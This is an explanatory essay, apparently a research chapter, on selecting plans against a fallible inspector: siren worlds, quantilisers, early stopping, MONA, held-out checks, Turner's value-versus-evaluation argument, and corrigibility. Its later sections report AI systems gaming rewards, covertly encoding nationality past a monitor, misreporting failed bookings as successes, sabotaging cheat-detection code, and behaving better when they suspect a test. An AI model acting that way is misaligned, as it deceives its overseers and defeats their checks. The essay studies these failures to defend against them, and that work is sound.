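Armstrong also considered ranking a limited random sample of futures. A sample of a thousand would almost certainly include no siren world, but probably nothing good either, and he guessed that people might need a trillion to find a good one. A reader suggested going through futures in random order and taking the first acceptable one, which Armstrong thought was better.

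Suppose one future in a million is acceptable and one in ten million is a siren world. Someone who ranks three million random futures and takes the top one gets a siren world about 26% of the time and finds neither about 4% of the time. Someone who takes the first future that passes gets a siren world about 9% of the time, however many futures they have to check.

Another way to search less is to consider only realistic futures. Armstrong imagined 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which charities to support or which of 25 AI systems to switch on. These give 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures. He thought a set this small was unlikely to include a marketing world. It was quite likely to include an acceptable one, because people would have picked decisions they believed mattered. He added that this holds only if none of the AI systems optimises for the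 inspector's verdict. A system that did would be running in half of the futures.

### How rare each kind of future is

Armstrong considers a search safe if the set of futures searched probably contains an acceptable one and probably contains no siren or marketing world. If a fraction *a* of futures are acceptable and a fraction *s* are siren or marketing worlds, a random sample has to be much larger than 1/*a* and much smaller than 1/*s*. In his example, *a* = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and *s* = 10⁻¹²⁰. A sample of 10¹⁰¹ futures would then contain about ten acceptable ones, with a negligible chance of a siren or marketing world. When acceptable futures are only ten times as common as siren and marketing worlds, no sample size meets both requirements.

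Armstrong chose these fractions for illustration and gave no evidence for them. One commenter objected that a small search contains, on average, the same proportion of bad futures as a large one. Armstrong replied that the proportion matters less than whether the set contains any siren worlds, because a single one will rank first.

The commenter then asked why a future with a very high verdict should be worse than a random acceptable one. The future with the highest verdict is probably not the one with the highest true value, but that doesn't imply it is worse than average. If verdict and value were unrelated among acceptable futures, the future with the highest verdict would on average be as good as one picked at random.

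Another participant gave a reason to expect worse results. A future becomes harder to improve as it approaches the best possible one, while exploiting a human bias stays about as hard. At some point, exploiting the bias becomes the easiest way to raise the rating. The argument is plausible, although the participant conceded that the top-rated future might still be very good.

The commenter also noticed that realistic futures already reflect human values to some extent, because people act to bring about what they value. This advantage may matter more than the size of the set. In the earlier example, where one option in 10,000 fools the inspector, a random set of 33 million options would still include more than 3,000 deceptive ones.

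### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a design that makes the source of the options explicit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser starts with a trusted base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and samples from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. When *q* is 1, it imitates γ, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

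Sampling from only a fraction *q* of γ multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. If *c(x)* is the harm done by action *x*, and harm is never negative, it follows that

expected *c(x)* under the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected *c(x)* under γ

For example, if people's ordinary choices cause an average of £10 of damage that the score ignores, a quantiliser with a *q* of 1% causes at most £1,000 on average. This limit holds even if nobody can describe or recognise the damage. Taylor also showed that no other strategy within this limit achieves a higher expected score.

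In the rare-deception example, deceptive options outrank all honest ones, so they all fall within the top 1% and make up 1% of it (0.0001/0.01). The honest options in the top 1% are worth about 1.89 on average, so the quantiliser's expected true value is 0.99 × 1.89 − 0.01 × 10, or about 1.8. That value stays roughly the same whether the quantiliser samples a thousand options or a billion. If the top scorer is chosen instead, the expected true value peaks at about 1.7 and falls to −5.3 by 10,000 options.

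| Fraction *q* | Deceptive share of choices | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −10.0 |

The bound holds for every *q*, but choosing a good *q* requires some idea of how rare deceptive options are. Someone who believed they were a hundred times rarer than they really are might choose a *q* of 0.01%, and the quantiliser would then pick only deceptive options.

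### Where the guarantee runs out

MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, because the factor of 1/*q* compounds with every choice. If a system samples from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions that a person would follow once in ten billion times could become certain. To keep the increase for the whole sequence within a factor of ten, the system would have to sample from the top 79% at each step, which is close to imitation. It could instead quantilise over complete plans, but it would then need a trustworthy distribution over them.

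The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution γ is. If γ causes a disaster one time in 20, the guarantee gives no protection when *q* is 1%. A language model already trained with RLHF may be a poor choice of base, because its training has favoured outputs that win approval. If that training had made one option in 200 deceptive, deceptive options could make up half of the top 1%.

Some goals require plans that people almost never produce. Suppose one human plan in a trillion would cure a certain disease. A quantiliser with a *q* of 1% would choose such a plan at most once in ten billion attempts. Finding one reliably would take a *q* of about one in a trillion, and the limit on harm would then be a trillion times the harm people normally do. In MIRI's example, a quantiliser trying to reduce cancer is unlikely to do it by giving people another fatal illness, because that plan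 is so improbable under γ, but a truly new treatment might be just as improbable.

A satisficer may also decide that the easiest way to reach its target is to build a maximiser. A quantiliser avoids this if people rarely delegate decisions to maximisers, which was probably a safer assumption in 2015 than it is today. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than something to build.

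Within these limits, the guarantee considerably weakens Armstrong's conclusion. The inspection criteria don't have to include a solution to the problem of value if good options are much more common than deceptive ones in a distribution people trust.

### Softer selection in current models

Developers can soften best-of-*n* sampling in a similar way by giving each candidate a probability that rises with its score, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots from images and instructions, with 75 candidates per choice. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some soft settings raised this by about 8–9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both task completion and safety violations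 under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the peak of the true reward, which it calls the hacking threshold. Finding this peak is computationally manageable if there is only one, but developers still need some measurement of the true reward.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the score instead of the selection rule. Reward models are most reliable on typical answers, so the paper's method subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look atypical. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for answers that exploit the reward model. An answer that is atypical because it is unusually good may lose points too.

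The usual RLHF penalty on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee than a quantiliser because, as in Kwa and colleagues' analysis, a model can make a very rare output much more likely while adding little divergence. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to 1% adds only about 0.15 nats. A quantiliser with a *q* of 1% has a divergence of 4.6 nats, but it can raise that output's probability to at most one in ten million.

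*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds that KL divergence doesn't measure how dangerous a change is or how hard it is to supervise. The strength of the penalty is also hard to set if nobody can tell when the system is exploiting its reward.

### Stopping training early

Another approach is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a stopping rule that guarantees this under certain conditions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function then corresponds to a direction in the space of policies, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

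A simpler case shows how the rule works. Suppose a system produces two goods in nonnegative amounts *x* and *y* that total at most 10. The true reward is *x* + 2*y*, but the proxy is *x* alone. The system starts at (1, 4), with a true reward of 9. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase *x* and leave *y* unchanged, which takes the system to (6, 4) and a true reward of 14. The total is now 10, so the system can increase *x* further only by reducing *y*. By the time it reaches (10, 0), the true reward has fallen to 10.

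When the system has to turn at the limit, the proxy starts to rise more slowly per unit of distance, at a rate of about 0.71 instead of 1. The rule tells developers to stop when this rate falls below

sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

where θ is the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. In the example the length is 1 and the angle is about 63°, so the threshold is 0.89 and training stops at (6, 4).

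However, caution can sacrifice true reward. If the true reward were *x* + *y*/2, the same rule would stop training at a reward of 8, when continuing would have led to 10. The rule also doesn't protect developers who are too confident. If they assumed an angle of at most 30° when the true reward was *x* + 2*y*, the threshold would be 0.5 and training would continue to (10, 0).

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the fall in every test, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

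They suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from an expert's judgement of the true reward. In Armstrong's setting, the expert is the inspector whom siren worlds fool, so the estimate could be far too small in the cases that matter most.

### Approving one step at a time

Karwowski and colleagues also found that the fall in true reward is less severe for agents that look only a short way ahead. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method that limits how far ahead an agent plans for itself. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high rewards at any later step, whereas MONA trains each action only on

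immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the action's results, of how much the action improves future prospects. This partly answers Carroll and colleagues' worry that a short-sighted system will serve clickbait, because an overseer who expects clickbait to damage users' trust can withhold approval.

MONA is meant to prevent tricks that take several steps, without the overseer having to work out what the trick is. Suppose an agent can block a camera now and collect an undeserved reward later. Under MONA, the later reward isn't used to train the first step, so the agent has a reason to block the camera only if doing so earns something immediately or looks useful to the overseer.

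Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first two, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and gave both methods the same rewards.

| Task | Result of ordinary reinforcement learning | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them | Correct but overly simple tests, which bad programs could pass | Lower measured reward, but better programs according to separate tests |
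| Remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | About the best score possible without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | With a long planning horizon, blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

In the loan data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow only 70% of the time, so there was a strong incentive to convey nationality. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the trained model described an English woman's finances more negatively than a Welsh woman's. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

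Keeping the approval separate from outcomes proved essential. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The agent then learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which the fixed copy detected. Using a prediction market to set the approval could have the same effect, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without telling anyone.

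MONA doesn't prevent a trick that takes only one step. The agent can still gain by flattering the overseer, or by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Armstrong's siren world is a trick of this kind, because the inspector approves the whole future at once. To use MONA, people would have to divide the plan into steps they could judge separately. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous in it, but they don't know how small that would be for a system far more capable than people.

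Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can find the best possible policy if the overseer's approval perfectly reflects the future reward that policy would earn. If the approval instead reflects the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Its success therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it.

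### Checks kept out of training

Farquhar and colleagues found the bad programs by running tests that were not used in training. Machine-learning researchers routinely keep a test set of examples that a model never trains on, to find out whether it has learned something general or only memorised its training data. A check on a system's conduct can work in the same way. If the check never affects the reward, training does not directly push the system to find the check's weaknesses.

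Training a system against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, which Farquhar and colleagues compare to breeding bacteria that resist a weak antibiotic. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the graders that score its models' outputs during training do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This removes a direct incentive to make the reasoning look innocent, so the reasoning remains more useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

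Developers can still weaken a check by acting on its results. Suppose a check catches 95% of flawed models and passes every sound one, and developers train new versions until one passes, then release it. They are taking the first acceptable option, as Armstrong's reader suggested. The released version has about a 0.6% chance of being flawed if 10% of the versions they train are flawed, and a 31% chance if 90% are.

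These figures assume that the check works equally well on every version. But after a failure, developers usually change the training data or the reward and try again. If the change removes the symptom the check detects but not its cause, later versions will contain more of the flaws the check misses. The developers are then optimising against the check, even though the model never trained on it.

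Using a check to choose between versions of a model wears the check out much more slowly than training against it does. Choosing the best of 20 versions provides at most 4.3 bits of selection, while a single training run may adjust billions of parameters thousands of times. Developers can slow the wear further by limiting how often they consult a check, learning only whether the model passed, and saving some checks for a final decision. But if a model fails the last unused check, they have to abandon the model or start wearing out that check too.

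### The cost of searching less

All these methods give up some measured performance. In the rare-deception example, a quantiliser with a *q* of 1% chooses options with an average verdict of about 4, while the top scorer among 10,000 has an average verdict of at least 5.45. Someone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the quantiliser was worse. If no options were deceptive, they would be right, since the top scorer would be worth 2.72 and the quantiliser's choice only 1.9.

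A developer who searches less may therefore look worse to customers and investors, who see the measured results but not the disasters avoided. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the risks are still limited and developers can usually detect and correct problems. Their advice is reasonable while those conditions hold, but it means developers wait to give up better measured results until systems are much more capable, when a rival could gain far more by refusing to do the same.

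People can also undo a limit accidentally. Suppose each run of a 1% quantiliser has a 1% chance of choosing a deceptive option, and a team runs it 100 times and keeps the result with the highest verdict. There is a 63% chance that at least one run chooses a deceptive option, which the team will then keep. This is the same risk as taking the top scorer among 10,000 options.

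## Systems that do not aim at the inspector's verdict

Quantilisers, early stopping and step-by-step approval all restrain a system that would raise the inspector's verdict further if it could. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks designers should not build a system to aim for a higher verdict in the first place. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he tentatively conjectures that difficulties such as Yudkowsky's edge instantiation arise only because people assume an agent must maximise some evaluation of its plans.

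### Wanting diamonds and wanting high ratings

Turner's usual example is a system meant to make diamonds. In one design, an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If training works exactly as intended, the actor aims for the grader's highest rating rather than for diamonds. It will make diamonds only if no other plan it can find gets a higher rating, so the grader has to be right about every plan the actor can find. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader will give some plans high scores for reasons unrelated to diamonds.

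An actor that pursues a judge's ratings can gain by misleading the judge, even without tampering with anything. For example, it might choose plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them after some thought. Einstein is dead, so the actor can't flatter or threaten him, but it still gains by finding plans that would have misled him. Turner therefore rejects any form of indirect normativity that makes a system pursue an idealised judge's ratings.

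Turner contrasts two ways a mother might get her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or make him care about doing what she would judge to be working hard. Turner calls the first child value-child and the second evaluation-child. Evaluation-child has a reason to study his mother's judgement, and a trick that impresses her without any work serves his aim. Value-child has no use for the trick, because fooling his mother or himself about how hard he was working would lead him to work less, which he doesn't want.

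Value-child still makes plans and judges them. In Turner's account of the child's first day at school, his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in mathematics, so he asks one friend about problem 3 and walks away. He uses his own judgement to choose between a few options, but he isn't aiming to get a high score from that judgement.

Value-child can also be badly wrong. One critic imagined him reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that surgery would cure his distraction, and asking a friend to operate. Turner accepts that value-child could make such a mistake, but says value-child isn't looking for it. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would fool him. If he considers three ordinary plans a day, he will come across such a plan about once every nine years. Someone who searches 10,000 plans for the highest rating will probably find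 one, and will then choose it.

Another weakness of a mind with several desires is that one desire can distort its judgment of what serves the others. In Turner's example, a taste for luxury leads an agent to see a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy and help people. Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to settle such conflicts internally.

Turner also argues that values of this kind need not be exact. If one student cares slightly more about marks and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who loses one of the many habits that lead them to sweets will still like sweets. In Cross and colleagues' railway network, by contrast, one wrong number among a billion could cause a crash, because the agent went straight to its highest-rated state.

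This is less reassuring if the influences do not stay separate. Turner himself expects that an agent might come to resemble a maximiser late in its development. If the influences had merged into one ranking of outcomes by then, the results about slightly wrong rankings could apply again.

### Reward as a chisel

Nobody can write a concern for diamonds into a neural network by hand, so training has to produce it. This seems to require an inspector again, because training needs a reward and somebody has to decide when to give it. Turner replies that a reward is a tool for shaping a system and need not describe what the system should want.

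The arithmetic of training supports part of this. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a system in situation *s* takes action *a* and receives reward *r*. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters *w*:

change in *w* = step size × *r* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network assigned to the action, and ∇ indicates which change in the parameters would raise that probability fastest. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward only scales the change, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it.

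Animal trainers already use rewards this way. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, a trainer may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly. The trainer does not want the dog to aim for this slight lift forever, but rewarding it moves the dog towards standing.

A reward that a system could earn by deception may therefore still teach the right thing. In another of Turner's examples, a trainer watches a robot through one-way glass and presses a button whenever it reaches the gold coin at the end of a maze. The robot could earn the same reward by covering the glass with a screen that shows it reaching the coin. If the robot never tries this trick, training never reinforces the trick, and the robot may come to want gold coins. Turner presents the case in an imagined dialogue with Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the distinction between inner and outer alignment.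 In the dialogue, Hubinger replies that trainers would in practice still have to worry about being fooled. The real Hubinger called the dialogue a fairly reasonable account of his views.

Paul Christiano made a related concession in comments on Turner's draft. He said a reward need not capture value exactly, as long as it matches value closely enough in the situations a system can reach that the system can't predict where the two differ.

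Turner thinks the early and middle parts of training matter most. A superintelligent system could secretly stop its own learning if it didn't want to change, or choose its own reward if it did. By then the official reward would make no difference. Developers should therefore concentrate on the period when the system's values are forming, which is also when they can supervise it most easily.

Turner supports this with evidence from people, whose brains contain reward circuitry but who do not generally try to maximise its output. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't seeking a future reward. In a medical case from 1986, a woman used an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain and found that it also gave her pleasure. She stimulated herself so often that she neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.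 Turner concludes that caring about one's family doesn't come from pursuing reward as such.

The same case also suggests that someone who finds a direct route to reward may abandon much of what they used to value. Turner considers the human evidence modest, at about one bit against the view that designers should align a system with its reward. One bit doubles the odds that the view is wrong. Differences between brains and artificial networks could weaken this evidence further.

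If reward shapes an AI's dispositions, even a correct reward can reinforce the wrong ones. Turner imagines a well-meaning AI that must not leave a laboratory without permission. A test leads it to believe that someone outside will die unless it leaves immediately, so it goes to help. Penalising it enforces the rule, but may also make it less inclined to rescue people.

### The inspector returns during training

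Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that human information about what is good still has to determine which plans a capable system carries out. In the value-child story, this information comes from the mother, but the story doesn't explain how she gives her son the right values. He might instead come to value challenges, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse marks. Similarly, developers who mistook pictures of diamonds for real diamonds might reward the plan that produced them, and could end up with a system that values pictures of diamonds.

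Turner answered that Shah was comparing an ideal version of one design with a flawed version of the other. If training gives each system exactly the motivation its designers intended, a system that cares about diamonds makes diamonds, but a system that cares about ratings makes them only if its grader is also nearly impossible to fool. Charles Foster, who took Turner's side, said that both designs need the right motivation, but the rating-driven one also needs a grader that withstands the system's best efforts to fool it.

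Shah thought both requirements came from the same difficulty, which is judging accurately what a system is doing and why. Developers who can't do this will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour and so produce the wrong values. On this view, the second requirement would add little, because developers who could judge well enough to form the right values would already have a reliable grader.

He acknowledged a gap in this argument. Judgement that solves 80% of the problem might be good enough for forming values, while a grader might need to solve more than 99% of it. This concession seems important because a reward during early training has to work for whatever an inexperienced system happens to do, while a grader that serves as a mature system's goal has to score correctly even the most misleading plan the system can find.

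By the end, Shah and Foster agreed on most of this but still preferred different designs. Foster thought a system seeking high ratings would be safe only while people maintained an external restraint that the system had no goal of preserving. Shah thought ratings had an advantage when people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can favour plans that help them find out. A system with fixed values can't wait for an answer in the same way unless waiting is one of those values.

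But training is also a search, and it selects for whatever the inspector approves, even if the system's goals don't include the inspector's verdict. The experiments with human feedback suggest that a model can learn to flatter users without ever forming a plan to win approval.

Turner answers that training adjusts an existing system in small steps, based on what that system has done, rather than searching over all possible plans. Turner borrows a comparison from David Udell, who points out that parents don't try to design a childhood in which excelling at every game would be good for the child no matter how brilliant the child is. Children can also avoid experiences that would change them for the worse, and a system that already had good values might do the same.

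This is a fairly strong reply to Armstrong's siren world, because a network would have to reach an elaborate, hidden atrocity through many small changes, each of which improved its reward. The reply is much weaker against simple ways of misleading people. Flattery is only a small step from politeness, and Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned within a few rounds of training to report failed bookings as successes.

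### A planner that doubts its own judgement

Another participant proposed a planner between Turner's two designs. It uses an evaluator, but treats each score as an estimate of how the plan would rate by some better standard. Before starting a wide search, it evaluates the plan of searching. It predicts that choosing the top scorer from an enormous set of plans will probably select one that its evaluator badly overrates, so it gives this method a low score and searches less.

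In the earlier example of rare deceptive options, such a planner would stop searching near the point where expected true value peaks. But like the designer of a quantiliser, it would need a good estimate of how common those options are, which here means estimating how often its own judgement fails.

The planner also has to regard a misleadingly high score as a mistake. Turner describes a man called Bill who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and doesn't care how. Shah pointed out that Bill's goal is coherent. Bill may carefully check that a brain operation would produce that belief, but he has no reason to check whether the belief would be true. A planner can correct its evaluator only by reference to something else it cares about, and designers still have to supply this.

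Even a system that cares about diamonds might need to make its own concepts more robust. Shah imagined such a system considering a manufacturing process that saves energy but leaves impurities. In huge factories, a saving of even 0.001% would matter a lot, so the system has a strong reason to ask how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Foster expected a careful system to notice the danger of gradually redefining its goal, and perhaps to commit to a fixed limit before accepting any impurities. This would preserve the system's concept of a diamond, but it wouldn't help if the concept was wrong from the start.

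### A smaller target

Designers who aim for corrigibility might not have to specify most human values. A corrigible system helps people notice and correct its mistakes, including by letting them change it or switch it off. Christiano's 2017 description also includes keeping people informed, helping them clarify what they want, and leaving them in effective control of their resources. People could then correct the system's remaining errors about their values as they discovered them.

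Yudkowsky has suggested that corrigibility may have a compact core. Humans and aliens might want very different things, but both would want an AI that let them correct it, and the principle behind this might be the same for both. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had dismissed earlier work on corrigibility as a collection of tricks that failed, but he became more hopeful, in large part because such a core might exist.

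Uncertainty about human values can give a system some reason to accept correction, but the reason may not last. Suppose a system estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the system first asks a person who knows the plan's value and will stop it if it is bad, the average is 6. But once the system is 99% confident in the plan, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. If the delay from asking reduces the plan's value by 0.2, the system will no longer ask.

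Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It does no harm if the system's confidence is justified. But a system that started with the wrong range of possibilities can also become 99% confident, and people will then be unable to correct it when they most need to. Wentworth thinks the problem mainly shows that designers have assumed the wrong kind of agent. He would like the person and the AI to act as a single system pursuing the person's values, with neither working around the other.

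### Whether approximate corrigibility repairs itself

Christiano argues that a system doesn't have to be perfectly corrigible at the start. If it is close enough, it will try to help people find where it falls short and to make any successor at least as correctable. He describes a broad basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which a system moves towards acceptable behaviour. A system with slightly wrong values about diamonds has no such tendency, since a correction would make things worse by its own standards.

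A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a system starts with 20 flaws. In each round of improvement, people use the system's help to remove half of its flaws, and two new ones appear. The number falls from 20 to 12, then to 8, then to 6, and settles near 4. A system that started with 100 flaws would approach the same level.

Now suppose that one new flaw in ten also makes the system conceal that flaw from people. Correction never removes these flaws, so about ten have accumulated after 50 rounds, even though the number people can find has stayed near 4. People tracking that number would see the expected improvement whether or not the system was concealing flaws. Christiano's argument therefore depends less on how many flaws a system has than on whether any of them affects its reports about itself.

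Yudkowsky doubts that the basin is broad. A system can better achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and controls more resources. Accepting correction conflicts with all three. He therefore expects a nearly corrigible system to become less corrigible as it grows more capable, and thinks training is unlikely to produce one that stays corrigible.

Christiano can answer that a corrigible system would use its greater capability to stay correctable. This works if the system's willingness to accept correction guides the rest of its planning, but not if it only restricts how the system pursues some other goal. Such a restriction resembles the 50-kilogram limit on the cauldron-filling agent, which the agent evaded by building other agents to carry the water. Yudkowsky's objection seems strongest against restrictions added afterwards. Christiano's claim depends on training being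 able to produce a willingness to accept correction that guides the system's planning.

### Defining manipulation

Some parts of corrigibility are easy to check without a theory of value. Developers can test whether an off switch works, whether a log is complete, and whether a system has copied itself to another computer. Manipulation of the people who decide when to use the switch is much harder to define.

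One proposal avoids human concepts by measuring information. It rewards a system when a person's commands carry information about its actions, and when its actions carry information about changes in the world. Wentworth objected with an example in which a screen asks whether a light should be on or off. The person enters 1 for "on", and the system places a coin heads up. It would have placed the coin tails up for 0.

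Each choice contains one bit, so the coin scores two bits. Turning on the light would also score two, so the score doesn't show which result the person wanted. A defender of the proposal replied that Wentworth had left out another term, which rewards information flowing from the world to the person's commands and is meant to make the controls intuitive. The example still shows why a measure of how much control people have must also account for what they are trying to control.

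Another participant in the discussion doubted that corrigibility was a smaller target, because a system has to understand many unstated limits to follow an order as people intend it. If it understood people that well, it seems they could just tell it to build a utopia. But to follow one order well, a system needs to understand only the limits relevant to that order, and it can ask when it is unsure. For example, it needs to know much less about someone to paint their kitchen the way they want than to know how they want the future to go.

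Manipulation is harder to confine in this way. A system that keeps people informed has to choose which facts to mention, and a selection of true facts can steer a decision. Rules against lying, hiding relevant plans and disabling oversight would forbid many clear cases without specifying what people should want. But deciding which other omissions count as manipulation requires some view of what matters to the person. Corrigibility therefore probably reduces how much of human value designers have to specify, but they still have to specify some of it.

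### What trained systems come to pursue

If Turner is right about reward, two systems could receive the same rewards for similar behaviour and still learn different things. Azarbal and colleagues, who include Turner, found evidence for this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They instructed a model to exploit the tests for its programs, discarded every response that did so, and trained the model on the honest responses without the instruction. The model still became more likely to exploit tests. In the honest responses, it had often reasoned about exploiting the tests, and training reinforced that reasoning along with the answers.

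An Anthropic study found a larger effect in the opposite direction. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, its other misconduct also increased. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

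They then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The reward was equally easy to fool in both versions, but the instruction apparently changed what the model learned from cheating, since following an instruction need not teach it to act against people's wishes.

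Together, these experiments support Turner's claim that a reward's accuracy doesn't determine what a system will value. Even if, as he also claims, the training signal need not be impossible to fool, fooling it is still a concern. In the Anthropic experiment without the special instruction, the effects of cheating spread well beyond the tasks on which the model had cheated.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing models that pursue the verdict itself. It trained models on more than 1,000 examples of gaming an evaluation in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a flawed scoring rule. The trained models preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when they could write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave high rewards. A habit of repeating particular tricks wouldn't easily explain either result.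 However, the models were imitating examples collected for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

Developers also try to instil principles directly. Schoen and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained its o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking restrictions or hiding information from users. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often referred to the possibility of a test, and further experiments showed that treating a situation as a test made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising inspections.

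*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used written descriptions of character and the models' own reflections on them to give three open models eleven personalities. These personalities withstood hostile prompts better than ones created by instructions alone, and the training had little effect on general ability. One of the eleven was malevolent. The method can make a disposition more stable, but people still have to choose a good one and check whether the model has acquired it.

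It is difficult to distinguish a system that cares about honesty from one that cares about appearing honest, because both behave the same way whenever they expect someone to check. Developers need either situations in which the system is confident that nobody will check, or a reliable way to read its motives from its internal activity. A more capable system will be harder to convince that it is unobserved. Either test would also become less reliable, as other checks do, if developers used it to decide which systems to keep.
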